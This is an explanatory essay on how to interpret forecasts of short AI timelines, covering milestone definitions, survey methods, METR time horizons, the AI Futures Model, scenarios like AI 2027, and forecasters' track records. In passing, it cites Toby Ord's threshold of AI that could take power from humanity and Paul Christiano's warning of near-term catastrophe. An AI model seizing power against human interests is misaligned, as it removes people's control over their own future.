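# How to weigh and discuss forecasts of very short AI timelines

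## What is a short AI timeline, and what exactly is being forecast?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named milestone, such as taking over a software company's programming, matching top experts in every intellectual field, or doubling the pace of technological progress. AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters make these forecasts, and governments and research groups use them to decide what to prepare for and how soon. The forecasts vary widely. AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In November 2026, a well-known group of forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027.

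Some of that gap is real disagreement about how fast the technology is moving. But some of it arises because people forecast different events under similar names, and because they (or the journalists who quote them) reduce a range of possible dates to a single year.

### Why AGI has no single arrival date

An AI timeline is usually a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but there is no agreement on which people, which work, or how much of it. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, notes that this definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The study also describes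 an attempt by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a score across ten mental abilities, on which GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses a much more demanding definition of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes a January 2026 interview in which Hassabis required every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. When the interviewer mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished people could agree that AI had already gone past AGI, Hassabis flatly disagreed.

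People who look at the same systems disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have said that it has, while DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (September 2026). In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (early 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud and plan for it, but once they are walking in thin mist they can argue for an hour about whether they have entered it.

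Ord keeps the term for discussing AI from a distance, but forecasters who want to check their predictions against events need more precise terms. The most detailed set comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which coding agents speed up AI research in 2027 until AI far surpasses people. It has two endings, one in which the leading developers slow down and one in which they race.

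### The milestones, from coding upwards

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, largely drop the word AGI and define a series of milestones instead. The first is the Automated Coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe in terms of a choice: if the top AI developer had to give up either its human programmers or its coding AI, it would keep the AI. The December 2025 model defines it more exactly as an AI that, if brought back to the present day and given 5% of the company's computing power, would get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without any AI. Because this compares AI alone with people alone, an AI could meet the definition while the company's engineers still added something.

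A company with an Automated Coder still has to decide which experiments are worth running. This takes what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has research taste at the level of the best human researcher. Under the test in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company has a SAR if it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI.

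Both milestones concern the work of building AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is much broader. It is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which Lifland and colleagues describe as AI that can automate all white-collar work. It comes after SAR because the forecasters expect automated researchers to do much of the work of developing it. The next milestone is superintelligence, which they define as AI that is better than the best humans at virtually everything, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The takeoff is the progression from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. In simulations with the December 2025 model, getting from SAR to superintelligence sometimes took months, and sometimes the acceleration faded until more computing power became available.

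High-level machine intelligence, the milestone in the surveys of AI researchers, does not fit neatly onto this ladder. The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues defined it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than TED-AI because it includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper, but looser because it compares them with workers in general rather than top experts. An older survey used the same name for a much lower standard, which machines would meet if they could carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

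The survey itself shows how much the wording matters. The researchers' median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. That gap seems surprisingly large, since a job is a bundle of tasks and the machines in the first question already do every task better and for less money than people. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the extra time that adoption takes and partly to how the questions were framed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues conclude from the survey's large framing effects that most of the experts had not thought much about forecasting AGI. Either way, anyone who quotes "what AI researchers expect" needs to say which question the researchers were answering.

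Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ord uses a somewhat lower threshold, such as AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or could take power from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours. He chose this threshold because most plans made today need to produce results before AI reaches it. Changes on this scale might begin before any system is expert at everything, or years after one is.

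### In the laboratory, in use, and in society

Because of that possible delay, Sarma and colleagues separate three dates for any capability. The first is when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. The second is when businesses and the public build it into products and everyday work. The third is when it measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

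Legg has given a short timeline for AGI and a long one for its deployment, so quoting only one could make him look like an enthusiast or a sceptic. At a conference in 2024 he stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reported that in the same conversation he called its practical deployment "decades away". He said costs would have to fall first and robotics would have to mature.

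The length of the delay for AI is uncertain. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across whole sectors. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, in which case earlier technologies would be a poor guide.

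The shortest forecasts mostly concern the first date. The tests for an Automated Coder and a SAR depend on what one leading company would choose to do with its staff, so either test could be met some time before outsiders could confirm it. The first date may matter most for safety, since a dangerous capability can do harm long before it is widely used. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, lists several other things people mean by a timeline, including the time until some impact in the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone can expect a SAR in 2027 without predicting when any of these will happen.

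### One forecast and three honest summaries

Even when the milestone is fixed, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution rather than a single date. It spreads probability over the coming years and leaves some for the distant future and for the possibility that the milestone is never reached. Readers usually see one of three summaries of this distribution. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the point by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the milestone has a 10% chance of having happened to the year by which it has a 90% chance.

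Probability curves for AI timelines tend to be lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive at any time afterwards, so the curve typically peaks in the near future and then declines over decades. This long tail makes the median later than the mode.

Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for when TED-AI will arrive, which Ord discusses, is a good example. Its most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

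About a quarter of the probability fell before the end of 2028, another 23 points between then and the median in 2030, and the next 40 over more than two decades. Even the most likely year, 2028, had a probability of less than one in five, since the 10% mark already fell in 2027. Ord also divides the same curve by American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

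Three reporters could have interviewed Kokotajlo that month and accurately reported three different forecasts. One could write that he thinks 2028 is the most likely year, another that he says 2030, and a third that he doesn't know, since it might be next year or 25 years away. Ord thinks "no idea when" comes closest to what a policymaker should hear, though he admits that it understates how much information the probability curve contains. Most people would take "four years" on its own to mean between three and five.

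This happened with *AI 2027*, where the year in the title was a mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, although his median had moved to 2028. In November 2025 the scenario's authors added a note to their website to correct the impression that they had predicted 2027 outright. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* told readers that the "doom timeline" had slipped, quoting Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030". His view had moved later, but anyone who compared 2030 with the 2027 in the title was comparing a median with a mode, which made the slip look bigger than it was.

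The early-2026 curve is out of date. On 10 November 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. On Kokotajlo's earlier curve, that chance was somewhere between 10% and 27%. Their SAR forecast is conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing development. If governments or companies did slow it and no SAR arrived in 2027, we would learn little about whether the forecast had been good.

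### How "short" came to mean a few years

What counts as a "short" timeline has changed as forecasts have moved earlier. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes the older usage in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). She recalls that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing because preparation could take decades. People with long timelines replied that there was no evidence it would arrive in the next 30 years or so, and that the harms of existing systems deserved the attention instead. In 2016, Karnofsky needed about 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

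By April 2025, when Toner published the essay, the forecasts of company leaders and many traditional sceptics all fell within about three to twenty years. A forecast of human-level AI in the late 2030s, once bold, had become the conservative position. Toner argues that the old case for waiting therefore no longer holds, since a sceptic who says "fifteen years" now agrees with what the worried side used to say. A year later, Ord's example of a long timeline was Ege Erdil's median forecast of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, judged that the most influential forecast of 2020, which centred on the 2050s, no longer looked plausible.

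Not everyone's timelines have shortened. *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter objected that timelines had shortened only among the people Toner knew in technology circles. The commenter described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them and answered "not in our lifetimes". One anecdote is weak evidence, and the physicists may not have used the latest systems. But the survey median of 2047 also lies outside Toner's twenty-year window. Her window fits the views of people who argue about timelines in public better than those of AI researchers as a whole, at least as of 2023.

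As of December 2026, a short timeline is best understood as a forecast that gives substantial probability to transformative AI within about three years, even if its median is later. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast had a median four years away, but it counts as a short timeline because it gave a 28% probability to an AI of the most disruptive kind arriving before January 2029.

### Forecasts current in late 2026

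Several prominent people revised their timelines in autumn 2026. Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal's magazine in October that AGI was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) notes that he had said five to ten years the previous December. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes the test he proposes, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

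Legg's milestone is "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. In September he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of it arriving by 2028. According to the news site Digg, on 25 November he raised this to a provisional 65% for arrival before 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, announced his own change of mind that month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to the trade publication Nextgov/FCW. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the most alarming statement, from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself.

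| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | date only | The Free Press Journal |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people can do | before 2028 | 65%, provisional | Digg |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years | date only | Patel's own post |
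| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | by 2030 | date only | Patel's own post |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | about 2028 | date only | Nextgov/FCW |
| Paul Christiano | A disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of the government | within six months | "a reasonable chance" | Mother Jones |

The dates cluster around 2028, but they are for different milestones. Hassabis and Legg work for the same company, and Legg gives the earlier date, but his is for "minimal AGI". What Hassabis calls AGI is what Legg calls "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported in December 2025 that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If he still expects that gap, he would place Hassabis's milestone in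 the early 2030s, later than Hassabis does.

People who agree on a definition of AGI can also disagree about when it will arrive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's predictions, accepts Hassabis's definition but wrote in 2026 that AGI will not arrive this decade.

Christiano's entry is a forecast of harm, so it comes true only if AI is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and people fail to prevent one. Mother Jones calls the warning an outlier and reports that even in the AI safety community, most people think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The forecast is also hard to score, because if May 2027 passes without a disaster, that will be nearly as consistent with a "reasonable chance" of 30% as with one of 5%.

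Legg's forecast will be easier to judge, because it has a number, a deadline and a test. The system must succeed at all the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and then teams with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. Even if minimal AGI existed in the last week of 2027, nobody could confirm it until well into 2028.

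## How are these forecasts made?

Nobody has an established method for predicting when AI will reach a milestone, so forecasters combine several rough ones. They survey AI researchers, pool the judgement of experienced forecasters, extend trends in test results, build mathematical models of AI research and write detailed scenarios. Long and short forecasts mostly come from different methods. The dates in the 2040s come from surveys, while the forecast of a SAR in 2027 comes from trends and models.

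### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, from autumn 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published in the previous year at one of six leading venues for AI research. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of those invited took part, compared with 4% in a larger survey by another team. A low response rate could distort the result if people who expect AI soon are more likely to reply. The journal version of the paper, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but the people with the strongest views in each group could still have been the most likely to answer.

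Each respondent supplied three points on a probability curve. Half of them estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The other half estimated the probability for three given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves, and the average passes 50% in 2047.

So 2047 is not the year that a typical researcher named. Suppose half of a group is certain that machines will reach this level by 2030 and the other half is certain that they won't before 2100. The average curve then stays at 50% from 2030 to 2100, although nobody thinks the chances are even. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so another analyst could draw a different curve from the same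 answers.

The form of the question also made a large difference. People who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who were given fixed dates and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047.

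The gap is even larger between the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence and the 2116 date for the full automation of labour. The first date comes from a question about tasks and the second from a question about occupations. Answers to the two questions were also more than 60 years apart in 2016 and 2022.

Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption, so slow adoption can explain the gap only if many people overlooked that instruction, which Grace and colleagues think is possible. They also suggest that the preceding questions affected the answers. Before the occupation question, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they already had a hard case in mind. The task question did not follow similar questions,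 and it alone told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.

Grace and colleagues could not say how much each of these contributed. The survey gave variants of its questions to different random groups, so few respondents, if any, had to reconcile the two dates. A change of wording that should hardly matter moved the answer by decades, so neither date is a very reliable measurement of when AI will arrive. Changes between survey rounds are more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same.

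The forecasts moved earlier again in the newest round, for which AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports a 50% date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the full automation of labour. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The gap between the two dates had narrowed to 56 years, but AI Impacts still could not explain it.

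This round had a response rate of 10%, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were about 21 months old when they were published, so anyone who cites 2042 as the view of AI researchers should add that it dates from the end of 2024. Grace and colleagues stress that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

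### Panels and prediction markets

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get more frequent answers. *Introducing LEAP* describes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it will question the same three groups over three years: AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments. The institute reports each group's median separately, so readers can see whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting makes more difference to the forecasts.

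Anyone can check the answers to many of the questions within a year or two. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the panel expected in late 2025 that the best AI would reach 14% accuracy in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems. The institute can use such questions to learn who forecasts well, but it cannot be sure that the same people will be right about AGI, a much less familiar kind of event.

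Survey results are easy to misreport, as one of the panel's questions shows. The institute described several possible speeds of AI progress and asked people to predict what share of the panel would later choose each one as closest to what happened. It then reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still predict that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. A blogger called titotal published an analysis of the error, and the institute corrected its report.

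Metaculus is a website where anyone who registers can submit forecasts. For a question about AGI, users enter probability curves over future dates, and the site combines them into a community forecast that gives recent entries more weight. Users compete for accuracy scores rather than money. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is an estimate of the event's probability.

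Both kinds of forecast can change within hours of a new result, and both have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues placed the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s as of early 2026. They also report that Metaculus estimates for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even under definitions that included robotics. But scoring and money do less to keep people accurate on AGI than on an election, because nobody has yet won or lost anything on whether AGI arrived, and a trader who expects it in 2035 has to tie up money for nine years to profit. Community forecasters also answer the exact question on the site, so their forecast may move when they expect AI to pass one of the listed tests, whether or not they expect it to change the world.

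### Extending a trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the trend behind many forecasts of short timelines. Most tests of AI become useless within a few years because the models get nearly everything right, and scores on a harder replacement cannot go on the same graph. METR solved this by describing every task by how long a human expert needs to complete it.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the method as METR first published it in 2025. METR combined three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks were single steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR ran each AI model on the tasks and estimated the task length at which it succeeded half the time, called its 50% time horizon. This was about two seconds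 for GPT-2, released in 2019. It was about five minutes for GPT-4 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the study.

The horizon describes how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI spends on it. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes, but it will fail on half of the tasks of that length.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In early 2026 it released an update, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, calculates that the horizon has doubled about every three and a half months since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the older rate and about 10-fold at the newer one.

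A forecaster who wants to turn this into a date has to choose a target. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and suppose the target is a task that would take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. The calculation is:

*time needed = doubling time × log₂ (target horizon ÷ current horizon)*

The target is 125 times the starting point, or almost exactly seven doublings. Seven doublings take about four years if each takes seven months, and about two years if each takes 105 days. The same measurement therefore supports a date around 2030 or around 2028, depending on how many years of past data the forecaster uses to fit the trend.

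The required success rate matters just as much. A company that wants AI to do a year's work unsupervised would probably not accept a 50% success rate, and horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest was 1.5 hours when LEAP surveyed its panel on the question. Going from 1.5 to 2,000 hours requires more than ten doublings, which take about six years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

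The 50% and 80% time horizons may no longer be moving together. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 jumped in early 2026, while its 80% figure stayed on the trend from earlier models. One suggested that measurement error had inflated the recent 50% figures, and another replied that some METR staff thought so too. Measurement error is a particular danger for the strongest models, because once a model can do most of the longest tasks in the set, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of results.

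LEAP's experts expected much slower progress than the trend implies. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and gave an even chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes little more than one doubling, or about nine months at METR's older, slower rate, so the experts seem to have left a lot of room for the trend to stall. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028, and the public's was 2037.

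The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributed much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power, but not once it used a large part. The essay's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Even so, it argued that two years of fast growth had left AI about two years ahead of the old trend. If the fast rate instead continued through 2027, models in early 2028 would have horizons of around six months, and the essay predicted that AI research itself would speed up from there.

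The most serious doubt is that the tasks leave out many features of real work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering and related fields, where AI is strongest. Each has clear instructions and automatic scoring, and none requires the AI to work with a colleague or negotiate with a supplier. METR rated how "messy" its longer tasks were on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found a similar trend for its more and less messy tasks, which is some reassurance, but this comparison covers only the lower half of the scale.

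Second Thoughts concludes that the 2025 study provided little evidence about AGI, and that AI may improve more slowly at other kinds of work. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a one-year horizon can do anyone's job. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of an Automated Coder, because an AI that only writes software could meet that definition.

### Modelling AI research itself

A trend line carries the past forward at the same rate. If AI begins to do a large part of AI research, the line should bend upwards, and a forecaster needs some way of estimating when and by how much. The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo's group released in December 2025 and has revised since, tries to calculate this. It works as a loop:

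1. The level of AI capability depends on effective compute. This is the computing power that went into training a model, adjusted upwards for better software that gets more out of the same chips.
2. The level of capability determines how much of the coding AI can do. The model adds this to the work of the company's programmers to get its total coding labour.
3. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from them. As AI improves, it contributes to research taste too.
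4. What the company learns makes its software more efficient. Together with new chips, this raises effective compute, and the loop starts again with a more capable AI.

Chip scarcity weakens the feedback. Faster programmers can write more experiments, but they still have to wait for computing power to run them. An AI that makes staff 1.7 times as productive therefore speeds up progress by much less than 1.7 times. A company also has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The earlier version of the forecasting model left out this delay, and when Lifland and colleagues included it in August 2026, the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower.

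The forecasters cannot tell from the loop alone how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. At first they estimated this level from METR's time horizons, but they later saw two weaknesses in this method. They could not tell which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon was enough. People also disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend would bend upwards. In August they added two alternatives, one based on uplift and the other on revenue.

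Uplift here means how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't speed them up, so the forecasters track the amount above 1. They assume this amount doubles at regular intervals until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

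The following dates come from the same formula, counted from August 2026, with one input changed at a time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | autumn 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | late 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

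The forecasters discuss all the alternative inputs themselves. The full model gives 32 in the median case, and using that figure hardly changes the date. The method's main advantage over time horizons is that an error about the endpoint shifts the date by only a few months.

The estimate of today's uplift matters much more, and it is poor. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study's range, which went up to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part in a study where they might have to work without it. The figure of 4 is the average answer in an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, and people may well overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo chose 2 as a compromise, partly because of a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

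Choosing the doubling time took similar judgement. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which is a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened this to about three and a half months, because the company's latest model was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower.

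The forecasters using the revenue method relate the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They extend this relationship and guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue figures are easier to find than a reliable measure of uplift, but revenue is less closely linked to coding. A company can earn more by giving customers a larger share of its chips, without its AI becoming more capable.

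Each forecaster then decides how much weight to give the three methods and adjusts the combined result by hand. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Eli Lifland moved the dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data.

Kokotajlo got almost the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three and the group acknowledges that its members may have leaned towards what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before settling on his own figures.

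In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from a METR estimate of progress at Anthropic that AI was already speeding up research there by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a speedup by then was less than 4%. The group took the model's many simulated futures, each with different inputs, and kept only those that reached 1.7 by November. In half of these, a SAR arrived by February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, that date was later.

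Filtering is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model has the right structure and only its inputs were off. But it keeps only the futures in which several inputs had extreme values. If the estimate of 1.7 is too high, or if the model misrepresents how research works, filtering on it makes the forecast date earlier because of that error. The group had only preliminary ideas about why the model had been wrong.

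It therefore also used simpler extrapolations that do not need the whole loop, and these gave dates for a SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of them use either METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so they are not independent of each other, but they show that the 2027 forecast does not depend on the filtered model alone.

### Writing a scenario

Forecasters can get a date from a model without imagining what the world would look like at that time. To write a scenario, they have to say what companies, governments and AI systems are doing in the same month, so they may notice that two of their assumptions conflict. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, each following from the one before. When they reached the end, they threw the draft away and started again. *AI 2027* also drew on trend extrapolations, comments from experts and wargames, in which people play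 the parts of companies and governments.

All this detail makes the story easier to criticise and check, but less likely to come true as a whole. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is about 11%. Yet readers can find a detailed story more believable than a more general claim that would be true whenever the story is, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

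The same arithmetic applies to a detailed scenario in which AI progress slows down. The low probability of the full story in *AI 2027* does not support long timelines, since a SAR could arrive in 2027 by many other routes. Kokotajlo and colleagues described their scenario as "one of many possible futures". Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

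A scenario can be useful even to people who think it unlikely. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how probable it is. They recommend that governments likewise plan for several possible AI futures, including ones with short timelines.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have also used it to make forecasts. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the growth of various measures with their growth in the scenario and estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. If that pace continued, the takeoff that the scenario sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The estimate rose to 75% when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories of predictions. By August, Kokotajlo was using about 75% based on newer data, which led him to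 move his forecast for an Automated Coder one month earlier.

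## How accurate have AI forecasts been so far?

The first forecasts of human-level AI were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that within a generation researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

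Sceptics are right to cite these failures. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, and they had just watched programs do things no machine had done before. Today's forecasters are in a similar position. But we can't learn from a few famous predictions how often experts are wrong, or in which direction. That requires collecting forecasts from a defined group before the outcome is clear. Most AI forecasts of this kind that can now be checked were made in 2022 or later, and unlike Simon's and Minsky's, they mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

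### Test scores since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about dangers to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the first 38 of the 172 questions to come due. Three asked how well AI would score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Another asked when AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. On average across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

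The four misses have much the same cause, since each question depended on how quickly language models would improve. But the participants were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

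Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared 18 months of progress with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and he himself had expected. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025, and readers can check those against the panel's own publications.

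One of the largest misses was on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems that can take a research mathematician hours or days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd's forecast was 32% by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% in September 2026.

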